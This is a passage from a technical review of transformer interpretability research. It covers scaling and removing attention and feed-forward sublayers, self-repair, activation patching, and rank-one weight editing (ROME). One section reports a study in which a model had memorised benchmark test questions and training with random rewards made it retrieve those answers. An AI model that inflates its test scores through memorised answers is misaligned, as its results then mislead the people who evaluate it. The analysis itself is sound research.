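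The effects of whole sublayers also varied with the kind of prompt. Li and colleagues removed each attention sublayer in turn and found that only 6 of 26 increased the probability of the remembered answer on both kinds of conflict and on prompts without a conflict. Only one feed-forward layer did so. A single multiplier for a sublayer may therefore help with one kind of prompt and hurt with another.

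Effects of individual heads don't simply add up either. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one helped the remembered answer against a persuasive paragraph, and then removed several together:

| Heads removed | Probability of the remembered answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Best 1 | 0.12 |
| Best 3 | 0.24 |
| Best 10 | 0.14 |

They explain the decline by mathematically analysing a two-layer model. The second-layer head uses information from the first-layer head to copy from the prompt. Without that information, the second head recalls the fact from memory instead. Removing both heads therefore removes this recall too. Path patching can't detect this interaction, because it holds every other head fixed.

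Heads in the same sublayer work in parallel, so they can't affect each other in this way. But scaling their combined output changes the input of every later head, which may change what some of those heads do.

### Tests that scale the scores

The most direct test of score scaling comes from Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*. They trained small models normally and then multiplied the attention scores by up to 16 when running them. At α = 1, a token typically spreads its attention over two or three others. At α = 16, one token receives most of it. The validation loss, which measures prediction error, rose as follows:

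| Design | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = 16 | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.80 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 20% |
| Kronecker | 1.84 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 16% |
| Independent | 1.87 | 1.96 | 2.12 | 2.28 | 2.38 | 27% |
| Gated | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.15 | 2.30 | 2.39 | 27% |

Dense models let heads mix information without restriction, Kronecker models mix heads only through one number per pair of heads, and independent models do not mix them. The gated design is a dense model in which each head's output also passes through a gate.

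Kerce and Fox conclude that the models still perform well because their heads have learned to select particular tokens, and that the higher loss comes mainly from overconfidence. Because loss is logarithmic, the damage is greater than it looks from the percentages. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, an increase of 16 to 27% means that perplexity rises by 35 to 67%. The loss figures also don't show whether the increase comes from overconfidence or from attention to the wrong token. Still, doubling the scores raised the loss by only 3 to 5%, a smaller increase than one would expect if attention depended on precisely calibrated weights.

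The models are also unusual in that they have fewer than 30 million parameters and were trained on school materials. In this test, the heads in every layer copied from the original token vectors instead of an evolving residual stream, even in the dense design. Attending to a single token may do less harm in such a model than in an ordinary one, where the stream at each position can hold information from many tokens.

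In principle, sharpening could also improve a model's answers. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) studies prompts in which one document contains the answer and the others are distractions. In one example from the paper, the correct document has a score of 9, misleading documents score 8 and irrelevant ones score 1. If each document is treated as a single token, the correct one gets 97% of the attention among 100 irrelevant documents, but only 21% if ten of those are misleading instead. Doubling all the scores would raise the 21% to 42%. The answers might still not improve, because a trained model may depend on the sharpness it had during training.

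*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) shows that changing the sharpness of attention can help in practice. The temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so a value below 1 sharpens attention and one above 1 spreads it out. Using a simplified model of learning from examples in the prompt, Demir and Doğan derived the temperature that minimises error when the test data differ from the training data. Changing the temperature from its trained setting also improved question answering in GPT-2 and Llama2-7B when the examples in the prompt were noisy.

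Models can also learn to work with sharper attention. *Learning to Focus* (2025) reports training a 2.7-billion-parameter model at temperatures of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. All four did better on average than the usual value of 1. The best was 0.4, which is equivalent to multiplying every score by 2.5. Sharp attention is therefore not harmful in itself, and if sharpening a trained model does harm it, the reason may be that its weights were learned at a different temperature.

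Many models direct a large share of attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. *Self-Improving is Often Sudden* (2026) describes a method that learned multipliers for this attention in five layers of a Qwen3.5 model. The multipliers ranged from 0.51 to 0.86, and reducing the attention improved accuracy. In the layer the paper examines closely, most of the reduction occurred in only two of 16 groups of heads. Multiplying the whole sublayer's output by a constant can't reproduce this, since it leaves the share of attention on the first token unchanged.

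### Is attention "finely controlled"?

Jin and colleagues' results don't show that attention is so finely controlled that amplifying it would fail. If it were, modest changes should often do serious damage, but in most of their tests, removing dozens of heads changed which of two answers the model gave without stopping it from giving either. This is good evidence that heads have different jobs, but little evidence about how precisely their strengths must match. The other work Yuan and colleagues cite, *UniBias*, reduces bias by manipulating selected attention and feed-forward components, so it too concerns what particular components do.

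Very large changes to some individual heads have little effect on performance. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports setting selected heads' attention between relevant tokens to values from 0.01 to 0.99 in EuroLLM 1.7B. Translation accuracy didn't change significantly for the two heads tested over the whole range, even though both normally attend to those tokens. The researchers suspect that other heads do the same job. Such redundancy would protect a model against changes to one head, but not against a multiplier that changes all the heads in a sublayer at once.

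Score scaling and head removal are only indirect evidence about output scaling. Since Yuan and colleagues' experiment, no study appears to have multiplied a whole attention sublayer's output by a range of constants and measured the results. The closest is *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026), which scaled down the outputs of selected heads in Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3.5-0.8B to try to make the models better at expressing uncertainty or checking their own work.

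None of Sadasivan's five variants produced a clean improvement. In one, the expression of uncertainty didn't change but factual accuracy fell by 7 points. In another, factual accuracy stayed the same while self-checking got worse. The only apparent success disappeared when Sadasivan repeated the experiment with a different random seed. These failures may reflect the choice of heads more than any sensitivity to scaling. In the Qwen model, the selected heads had almost the same average outputs for correct and incorrect responses, with cosine similarities of 0.96 or more. The experiments also never increased a head's output, so they can't show what amplification does.

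A signed version of Jin and colleagues' gradient score would be a more direct test. Summing it over the heads in each layer would show whether slightly amplifying attention helps or hurts on a given prompt, and how much the heads' effects cancel out. The score would describe only small changes around α = 1, so testing a factor as large as 5 would still require running the model with the scaled output.

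## Removing attention or feed-forward layers

Removing a sublayer is the same as multiplying its output by 0. Researchers have tested this multiplier far more often than any multiplier above 1, because a model with fewer sublayers is smaller and faster. Several models lose very little performance when their late attention sublayers are removed, and much more when the feed-forward layers at the same depth are removed. This is evidence against the idea that attention is so finely balanced that amplifying its output harms the model, since removing that output should then harm it too.

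### Deleting late sublayers

He, Sun and colleagues proposed pruning attention sublayers in particular in *What Matters in Transformers?* (2024). Lei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, use the same method and describe how it ranks sublayers. With $x$ for the stream before a sublayer and $f(x)$ for the update, the score is

$$S = 1 - \cos(x,\; x + f(x)),$$

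and the sublayers with the lowest scores go first. The score depends only on how far the update turns the stream. Because pre-norm streams grow with depth, late updates tend to turn them less and so to score low. But a low score doesn't show that an update is useless. An update one-tenth as long as the stream and perpendicular to it scores only 0.005, and it may still decide between two tokens with nearly equal logits.

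Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, skipped sublayers in the last third of two Llama 2 models without retraining them. These are average scores on four benchmarks:

| Model | Nothing skipped | Attention skipped | Feed-forward skipped | Both skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 54.3 | 52.5 | 43.4 | 42.1 |
| Llama2-13B | 58.5 | 56.8 | 48.2 | 45.4 |

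In the 13B model, skipping attention cost 1.7 points and skipping the feed-forward layers cost 10.3. (Tyukin and colleagues put the feed-forward loss at 13.1 in their text, but that is the loss for whole layers.)

The averages make late attention look more dispensable than it is. One of the four benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the models with layers skipped scored higher on it than the intact ones. Excluding TruthfulQA, skipping attention lowers the average by about 3.5 points and skipping the feed-forward layers lowers it by about 15. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, skipping attention does more harm than skipping the feed-forward layers. The 7B model scored 46.6 intact, 43.9 without its late feed-forward layers and 39.4 without its late attention.

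That reversal disappeared when Tyukin and colleagues kept the last layer intact and skipped sublayers only in the layers before it. The 7B model then scored 42.5 on MMLU with attention skipped and 39.4 with feed-forward layers skipped. In the 13B model with feed-forward layers skipped, keeping the last layer lowered the MMLU score from 53.4 to 20.4, worse than guessing among four options. They suspect that the last feed-forward layer performs poorly on input changed by the earlier deletions. If so, the drop in score after a deletion reflects both what the deleted sublayers did and how the remaining layers handle unfamiliar input.

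*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the effect of deleting parts of only the last layer of Llama2-7B, the model in which Yuan and colleagues compared the three sites. On 100 samples from a collection of books, the intact model had a perplexity of 7.60. Perplexity rose to 7.65 without the last attention sublayer, 12.35 without the last feed-forward layer, and 13.37 without either. Men and colleagues conclude that the last feed-forward layer works as part of the token classifier, together with the output matrix. The result concerns only one layer, and an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on a few tokens.

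### How early attention becomes dispensable

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, looked for the depth at which a model can work without attention. They asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0, about real places and people and about invented ones, such as the country "Norlandia". The model should answer questions about the real ones and decline the rest.

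| Attention removed from layers | Declined invented questions | Answered real questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100% |
| 20 to 25 | 65% | 100% |
| 17 to 25 | 75% | 95% |
| 13 to 25 | 5% | 0% |

Removing attention from four more layers turned a working model into one that couldn't answer anything. The evidence is thin for Galeone and colleagues' interpretation of the rise in refusals as a gain in honesty. All the percentages are multiples of five, which suggests 20 questions per group. If so, the rise from 60% to 75% comes from three questions. The collapse below layer 17 is much too large to be sampling error. The questions were short and each asked for one fact, so the model may have finished moving the relevant name to the final token by layer 17. A task that combines several parts of a long document could need attention in later layers.

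Nishikawa and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia-410M, removing either all the attention outputs or all the feed-forward outputs from a chosen layer onwards. They then checked where the intact model's top token ranked in the damaged model's prediction. A rank of 1 means that the token stayed on top. For the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when", the ranks include:

| Removal starts at layer | Rank without attention | Rank without feed-forward layers |
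|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 |
| 2 | 7 | 68 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 |

Removing feed-forward layers changes the top predicted token far more often than removing attention does, but only when the removal starts early. When it starts between layers 10 and 16, removing feed-forward layers changes the top token slightly less often. Entropy, which measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are, still shows a large effect. When removal started at layer 12, entropy changed by 5.0 nats without feed-forward layers and by 0.6 without attention. Removing feed-forward layers therefore badly distorted the probabilities while the top token hardly changed, so accuracy alone would not reveal the damage.

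Nishikawa and colleagues show these curves for only two prompts in one small model, and they didn't repeat the test with gentler methods, such as replacing the output with its average.

### Where losing attention does more damage

Lei and colleagues found the opposite ranking in dense retrievers, which are models that turn a whole text into one vector so that a search engine can match queries with documents. They removed the lowest-scoring sublayers from E5-Mistral, a finished retriever with 32 layers. In a separate experiment they removed sublayers from Mistral-7B first and then trained it as a retriever. The table gives the average quality of the search results on 13 datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100:

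| Removed | E5-Mistral, no further training | Mistral-7B, trained after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| 8 attention sublayers | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| 16 attention sublayers | 2.7 | 53.7 |
| 8 feed-forward layers | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| 16 feed-forward layers | 24.7 | 55.3 |
| 16 whole layers | 12.9 | 52.6 |

Their explanation is that a retriever has to use attention to gather the meaning of the entire text in one place, whereas a model that writes one token at a time can often rely on nearby tokens. But the second column suggests that the finished retriever fell to 2.7 probably because its remaining weights had adapted to attention outputs that were no longer there, and not mainly because the lost computation was indispensable. A model trained without those 16 attention sublayers scored only 1.6 points less than one trained without 16 feed-forward layers. The score for removing whole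 layers also supports this interpretation, since deleting 16 attention sublayers together with 16 feed-forward layers did less damage than deleting the attention alone, although the method ranks whole layers separately and may have picked different ones.

Attention also mattered more than the feed-forward sublayers in a study of Llama2-7B, the same model whose performance barely changed when its last attention sublayer was removed. In *Efficient LLMs with AMP*, Mugnaini, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) pruned attention heads and feed-forward neurons whose outputs were small. They removed 30% of the model's parameters, retrained it briefly and averaged its accuracy on five tests of common-sense reasoning. The intact model scored 69.0. Pruning both heads and neurons gave 61.0, pruning only neurons gave 56.9, and pruning only heads gave 37.6. Guessing would give about 35, because two of the tests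 have two options and the others generally have four.

The parameter budget explains most of this difference. Attention holds about a third of the parameters in each layer, so removing 30% of the total from attention alone meant deleting 30 of the 32 heads in every layer. Removing the same number of parameters from the feed-forward layers left more than half of their neurons in place. Mugnaini and colleagues point this out. Their result supports only the undisputed claim that a model can't work with nearly all of its attention removed.

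The other studies counted sublayers instead of parameters. Tyukin and colleagues removed about 11% of the layers' parameters when they skipped a third of the attention sublayers, and about 22% when they skipped a third of the feed-forward sublayers. A comparison per sublayer therefore favours removing attention, while one per parameter favours removing feed-forward neurons. The comparison per sublayer is more relevant to amplification, because Yuan and colleagues multiplied the output of one sublayer at a time, regardless of how many weights produced it.

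How deep in the model each study removed attention explains much of the remaining disagreement. Tyukin et al. and Men et al. removed attention only from late layers. Mugnaini et al. removed heads from every layer, including the early and middle ones that Gemma 2-2B needed. Lei et al. removed half of all the attention sublayers, too many to come from the last third alone.

Results also depend on which parts are removed, and pruning studies look for the parts whose removal does the least damage. When Mugnaini and colleagues removed the 9% of parameters they ranked least important, the score fell from 69.0 to 67.7. Removing a random 9% lowered it to 62.4. As a check on their ranking, they also removed the 9% ranked most important, which lowered the score to 36.0, close to guessing. Successful pruning therefore describes the most expendable components rather than typical ones, whereas Yuan and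 colleagues' sweep covered layers regardless of whether they were expendable.

### How later layers make up for a removal

A sublayer may contribute a lot even if removing it barely hurts performance. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they deleted one attention layer, another compensated for it. This surprised them because the models had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have made the models robust to missing parts.

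McGrath and colleagues also found that late feed-forward layers lower the probability of the most likely token. That may be why Pythia-410M's predictions became too concentrated in some of the tests without feed-forward layers.

Rushing and Nanda studied such self-repair more systematically in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They found late feed-forward neurons that partly cancel an earlier attention head's output, and cancel less of it once the head is removed. They attributed part of the repair to normalisation. If removing a component shortens the residual stream vector, the final normalisation layer divides by a smaller number, which increases the effect of the remaining components. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

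Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. In their account, the components that appear to step in after a removal were opposing the removed component all along, and the removal only ends the opposition. They tested this on four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the answer. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. They set the activation to

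$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\, \frac{a - a'}{2}.$$

The dose λ is 1 in the intact model. At 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement. Between −1 and 1, the contribution $E_r$ of a later component $r$ to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the core. If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal in the intact model and stops opposing it as the signal disappears. A true backup's contribution would instead stay constant until the core failed, and only then rise.

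Of the 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. This proportion may not hold for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues chose these for promoting or suppressing words about truth. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

Their formula shows that setting a neuron's activation to zero can fail to remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Setting it to 0 on a true statement corresponds to λ = −2, so the neuron now indicates "false" twice as strongly as it would on an ordinary false statement. Setting it to 0 on a false statement corresponds to λ = 2, which doubles the correct signal.

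Compensation can also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* found that suppression weakens as retrieval heads are removed. In Pythia-410M, the suppression has almost vanished after ten heads are removed, so removing more can trigger little further compensation.

Later layers also undo part of what earlier ones write even when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the total updates of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each update tended to point partly against the one before it. The cosine similarity averaged about −0.2, which means that the second update cancels about a fifth of the first if the two are equally long. Updates from layers further apart did not tend to oppose each other. The pattern was absent early in training, and it involves both attention and feed-forward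 layers.

Their most relevant finding for amplification is that the correction grows roughly in proportion to the earlier layer's contribution. Multiplying a layer's output by 5 should therefore trigger a stronger correction, which could explain why amplifying one sublayer often gains little. But the five families include Llama 3 and not Llama 2, so it's unclear whether this explanation applies to Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

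Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured how well models recover from a rotation in the residual stream instead of a deletion. At a layer about an eighth of the way through each of ten models, Guda took the few directions in which prompts differ most, excluding the predicted token's direction, and rotated the stream's component along them by about 102 degrees. By the second-to-last layer, that component was only 0.19 to 1.72 degrees from its normal orientation in the seven dense models. The three mixture-of-experts models recovered less, with up to 4.7 degrees remaining, and about 30 degrees in the largest of them when the prompts were more varied.

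Later layers could produce this recovery, which Guda describes as repair, without responding to the damage. If their usual updates add up to 30 times the length of the rotated part, the total will be less than 2 degrees off, even if the rotated part stays at right angles to its proper direction. Because the stream grows so much with depth, this dilution could account for much of the recovery.

### Why tolerating removal doesn't mean tolerating amplification

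Multiplying an attention output by 5 changes the stream four times as much as removing it does, and in the opposite direction. In the earlier example of an update of length 1 perpendicular to a stream of length 7, removing the update turns the stream 8 degrees from its ordinary direction, and setting α = 5 turns it 27 degrees.

The direction of the residual stream matters a great deal. Guda also disturbed the part of the stream outside the few directions above, which covers nearly all of its dimensions. Halving this part shifted the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.047 nats on average. Scrambling its direction while roughly preserving its length shifted them by 2.8 nats, about 60 times as much. Halving most of the stream is close to scaling all of it, so the stream's direction stays almost unchanged, whereas scaling a single sublayer's output changes that direction.

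One can make a rough estimate of how the cost grows with α. Scaling the attention output is equivalent to scaling the weights that produce it, and training has already adjusted those to reduce the loss. On text like the training data, a small change of α in either direction should therefore bring no average gain. Near α = 1, the loss $L$ is then approximately

$$L(\alpha) \approx L(1) + c\,(\alpha - 1)^2,$$

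where $c$ is the cost of removal. By this formula, doubling the output costs as much as deleting it, and α = 5 costs 16 times as much. For the last attention sublayer of Llama2-7B, Men and colleagues' perplexities imply a removal cost of 0.0066 nats. Sixteen times that is 0.105 nats, which would raise the perplexity from 7.60 to about 8.4. This would be a noticeable loss, though not a collapse.

The estimate is crude, because α = 5 is far from 1. For the last feed-forward layer, the same formula predicts a perplexity of about 18,000, which is surely outside the range where the formula holds. The estimate also concerns average loss on ordinary text. On a task such as CounterFact, where the aim is to follow the prompt, changing α could help even if it made general predictions worse.

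Counterweights also complicate the extrapolation. Suppose a component adds 2λ to the correct answer's score and a counterweight adds −0.8λ, for a net contribution of 1.2 at λ = 1. Removing the component lowers the score by only 1.2, so a researcher would underestimate its contribution. At λ = 5, the net contribution would be 6 if the counterweight grew in proportion to λ, but 9.2 if it stayed at −0.8. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levels off once the core's signal has gone past full reversal, but they did not test doses above 1, so nobody knows where it levels off in that range.

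A more basic difference is that removing a sublayer leaves a prediction based on everything else, while amplifying it to an extreme leaves one based on that sublayer alone. A model can therefore predict well after the removal but badly after the amplification.

The removal studies count against the idea that late attention outputs in Llama 2 must have exactly the right strength. Any damage from α = 5 at those depths more likely comes from the size and direction of what amplification adds. Deleting attention in the middle layers can destroy the output, so attention is clearly necessary there, but this doesn't show that its strength must be precise. No study appears to have deleted and amplified the same sublayers on the same prompts. Adding α = 0 to Yuan and colleagues' sweep would show how closely sensitivity to deletion matches sensitivity to amplification.

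## Replacing activations and editing weights

Replacing a component's activation can show what information the activation carries, whereas removing the component shows whether the model can work without it. Activation patching copies an activation from one run (the source) into another (the target), usually to test whether the target's answer changes to the source's. Replacing the residual stream often changes the answer, while replacing one sublayer's output usually has very little effect. Yuan and colleagues found a similar ranking for amplification, but for replacement, most of the difference arises because the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs, so replacing one output changes only one term.

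### How much each replacement carries

Because the stream is a running sum, replacing it after layer $l$ adds the difference in every term so far (asterisks mark the source run):

$$h_l^* - h_l = (h_0^* - h_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left[(a_k^* - a_k) + (m_k^* - m_k)\right].$$

Replacing one attention output adds one term of this sum, $a_l^* - a_l$. For the stream after the sixteenth layer, the sum has 32 terms.

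Suppose the source run answers "Paris" and the target run answers "Rome", which leads "Paris" by 3 in the target run. Suppose also that each of ten layers moved the source run 0.4 further towards "Paris" than it moved the target run. Replacing the target run's residual stream after those layers with the source run's shifts the score difference by 4 and changes the answer to "Paris". Replacing only one layer's contribution shifts it by 0.4, so the answer stays "Rome", even though all ten layers matter equally.

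A stream patch affects only the tokens where the experimenter applies it, so later attention heads can still copy target information from unpatched tokens. Patching the final token after the last layer always reproduces the source's prediction, so success in a very late layer is uninformative. The useful result is the earliest layer at which the patch works.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, replaced activations to find where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. They ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually stopped the model from producing the correct answer. In the third, they kept the same noise but restored chosen activations to their values from the first run.

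Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring activations raised it again by these amounts:

| Restored | Where | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Stream after one layer | Last token of the subject, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Feed-forward outputs of ten layers | Last token of the subject, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
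| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | About 8 |

Meng and colleagues restored sublayer outputs in windows of ten layers because restoring a single one had a negligible effect. The table therefore compares one residual-stream vector, which already contains the updates of 16 layers, with ten sublayer outputs. The size of the stream's advantage is also uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives a restored probability of 15.0% for both the stream and the feed-forward windows, which would make both effects about 6.5 percentage points.

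Feed-forward outputs matter more than attention outputs at the end of the subject, but less at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues propose that feed-forward layers retrieve properties of the subject while the model processes the subject's name, and that attention later copies those properties to the final token.

Their best evidence for the first step comes from another test, in which they restored the stream at the subject's last token but held the feed-forward outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring the stream then lost its effect in the lowest layers but still worked in higher ones. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead produced no such contrast. The restored vector is the same in both versions of the test, so patch size can't explain the difference.

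The pattern does not hold for every fact. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token is in "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric", the last word of the name. Early attention at the subject also appears to be more important in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL.

### A successful stream patch doesn't identify the component

Minder and colleagues tried both kinds of patching on a Llama-3.1-8B model that they had fine-tuned to follow an instruction either to use the context or to ignore it. They copied activations at the final token between prompts that differed only in this instruction. Replacing the residual stream after about layer 16 switched the model's choice. This showed by which layer the instruction had taken effect, but not which sublayers had added it to the stream. Replacing the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the choice, which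 showed that those sublayers had added it.

Stream patching was more misleading for locating the remembered answer. It suggested that the answer arrives mainly after layer 18 and is complete only after layer 24. Patching attention outputs showed instead that layers 13 to 18 bring in most of the answer and that layer 24 is one of the inhibition layers mentioned earlier. A failed stream patch at layer 20 can mean that the answer hasn't arrived yet or that a later layer will override it, and the stream patch alone doesn't show which.

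Minder and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward outputs of every layer at the final token. The source's remembered answer reached an average probability of at most 54%, compared with 86% when they replaced the attention outputs of just seven layers. Attention did better even though fewer of its outputs were replaced, so the number of replaced outputs can't explain the difference. The result agrees with causal tracing, in which attention also dominates at the end of the prompt. Minder and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers at the final token mainly convert information into a form that later layers can use.

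### Copying activations between two versions of a model

The source and target can also be two versions of a model, which isolates what training changed. Yan, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026) studied why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves on some mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning with random or incorrect rewards. They argue that the model had already memorised test questions and that the training made it retrieve the answers more often.

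Copying feed-forward outputs from the trained model into the original one recovered more accuracy than copying attention-head activations. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter version showed the same ranking on 38 questions, but both effects were small, with an area under the recovery curve of 0.079 for feed-forward layers and 0.050 for attention. The recovery was largely absent in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which showed no sign of having memorised the tests. It was also absent in Qwen3-8B, which did show signs of memorisation, so the ranking may not extend even to closely related models.

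Yan and colleagues describe layers 18 to 20 as the trigger for retrieval. Their patching results only partly support this, since recovery was already high in the early layers and stayed high until layer 20. They also restored the original feed-forward weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model, which lowered its score from 98% to 86% on the MATH-500 questions they classed as memorised. The original model scored 78% on these questions, which is hard to reconcile with their definition of them as questions it had answered wrongly.

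The reverse test shows how much the trained weights depend on each other. Yan and colleagues kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 and restored the original weights everywhere else. On another benchmark, MinervaMath, the resulting model scored 46%, compared with 50% for the original model and 88% for the fully trained one. Those layers evidently contribute to the gain, but keeping only their trained weights preserved none of it.

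### Patching part of a vector

A researcher who wants more precision than a stream patch allows can replace only the component of the stream along one direction. With $u$ for a direction of length 1, $h_s$ for the source's stream and $h_t$ for the target's, the patched stream is

$$\tilde{h} = h_t + u\,\big(u \cdot h_s - u \cdot h_t\big).$$

Minder and colleagues trained such a direction at layer 16 to switch the model between the context and its memory.

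In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a patch like this can change the answer without revealing how the model normally computes it. Take a vector with two coordinates. The first is 1 on the source prompt and −1 on the target prompt, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but later layers would change the answer if it were 1. Patching along the diagonal, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives

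$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The patch changes the answer by using a difference that the model ignores to activate a pathway that neither prompt uses. The changed answer therefore doesn't show that the diagonal carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

Replacing the whole vector exposes the problem in this example. The second coordinate is also 0 in the source, so a full replacement changes nothing. Feed-forward neurons are especially prone to this problem. A layer with four times as many neurons as the stream has entries must map at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space to zero, which leaves many directions along which activations vary between prompts without affecting the output.

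Minder and colleagues' direction passes the simplest check, because replacing the full stream around the same layer also switches the model's choice. They also report that models that follow the instruction better tend to have a larger gap between the two instructions along this direction, with a correlation of 0.908. This supports their interpretation but doesn't prove it, because the value along $u$ in the example above also separates the two prompts, although the model never uses that difference. A trained direction could still be partly a mixture of this kind.

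### Writing one key-value pair into a matrix

Meng and colleagues also tested their account of recall by editing weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second feed-forward matrix $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. $W$ multiplies a column vector of neuron activations $k$ to produce the layer's output $Wk$.

To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME first averages the neuron activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" over several texts to get the key $k_*$. It then searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the feed-forward output at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower. Up to this point, the method is a form of activation replacement. The last step makes the replacement permanent by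 changing $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$.

Many matrices would satisfy that condition. ROME chooses the one that disturbs other outputs least. Let the columns of $K$ be existing keys and let $V$ contain their values. If $W$ already minimises the squared error $\lVert WK - V \rVert^2$, then

$$W C = V K^\top, \qquad C = K K^\top.$$

Minimising the same error subject to $\hat{W} k_* = v_*$ adds a Lagrange multiplier, a vector $\Lambda$:

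$$\hat{W} C = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the edit:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda u^\top, \qquad u = C^{-1} k_*, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{u^\top k_*}.$$

Meng and colleagues assume that the original $W$ is optimal in this sense. The assumption isn't essential, because minimising the total squared change in the outputs for existing keys gives the same formula. They estimate $C$ from the neuron activations for 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

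The formula also shows what happens to any other key $k$. Its output changes by

$$\hat{W} k - W k = g(k)\,(v_* - W k_*), \qquad g(k) = \frac{u^\top k}{u^\top k_*}.$$

Every input therefore receives the same correction, scaled by how closely its key matches the edited key. The scale factor is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key with no overlap with it.

The three-neuron layer from the earlier example can illustrate this. Its value vectors are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the activations (2, 1, 0) produce the output (1, 2). Let the first coordinate now be the score of the new answer and the second that of the old one, and let the desired output be (3, 1). With $C$ equal to the identity matrix, the results are:

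| Activations | $g(k)$ | Original output | After the edit | After doubling the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0), the edited key | 1 | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 4) |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.4 | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1, 2) | 0.2 | (7, 0) | (7.4, −0.2) | (14, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (6, 0) |

Uniform scaling can never produce the desired output, since every positive multiple of (1, 2) still favours the old answer. The edit changes the direction of the output for one key and affects other keys less. But it also changes the preferred answer for the second key, which belongs to another subject. The matrix $C$ reduces this kind of damage. If the first neuron is often active in ordinary text, so that its entry in $C$ is 4 instead of 1, then $g$ for the second key falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The output for that key becomes (0.5, 0.75), which still favours the old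 answer.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes the edit as a column vector multiplied by a row vector, added to the original matrix. The edit is called "rank-one" because each column of the change is a multiple of the same vector. It can alter every entry of the matrix, but only in this pattern, whereas a whole-matrix update could alter them in any pattern.

### Results on edited facts

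Meng and colleagues introduced CounterFact to test such edits. For each edit, they checked whether the model preferred the new false answer on the original prompt, whether it did so on reworded prompts, and whether it kept the correct answers for similar subjects. The figures for GPT-2 XL are percentages of successful cases:

| Method | Original prompt | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects unchanged |
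|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one feed-forward matrix | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
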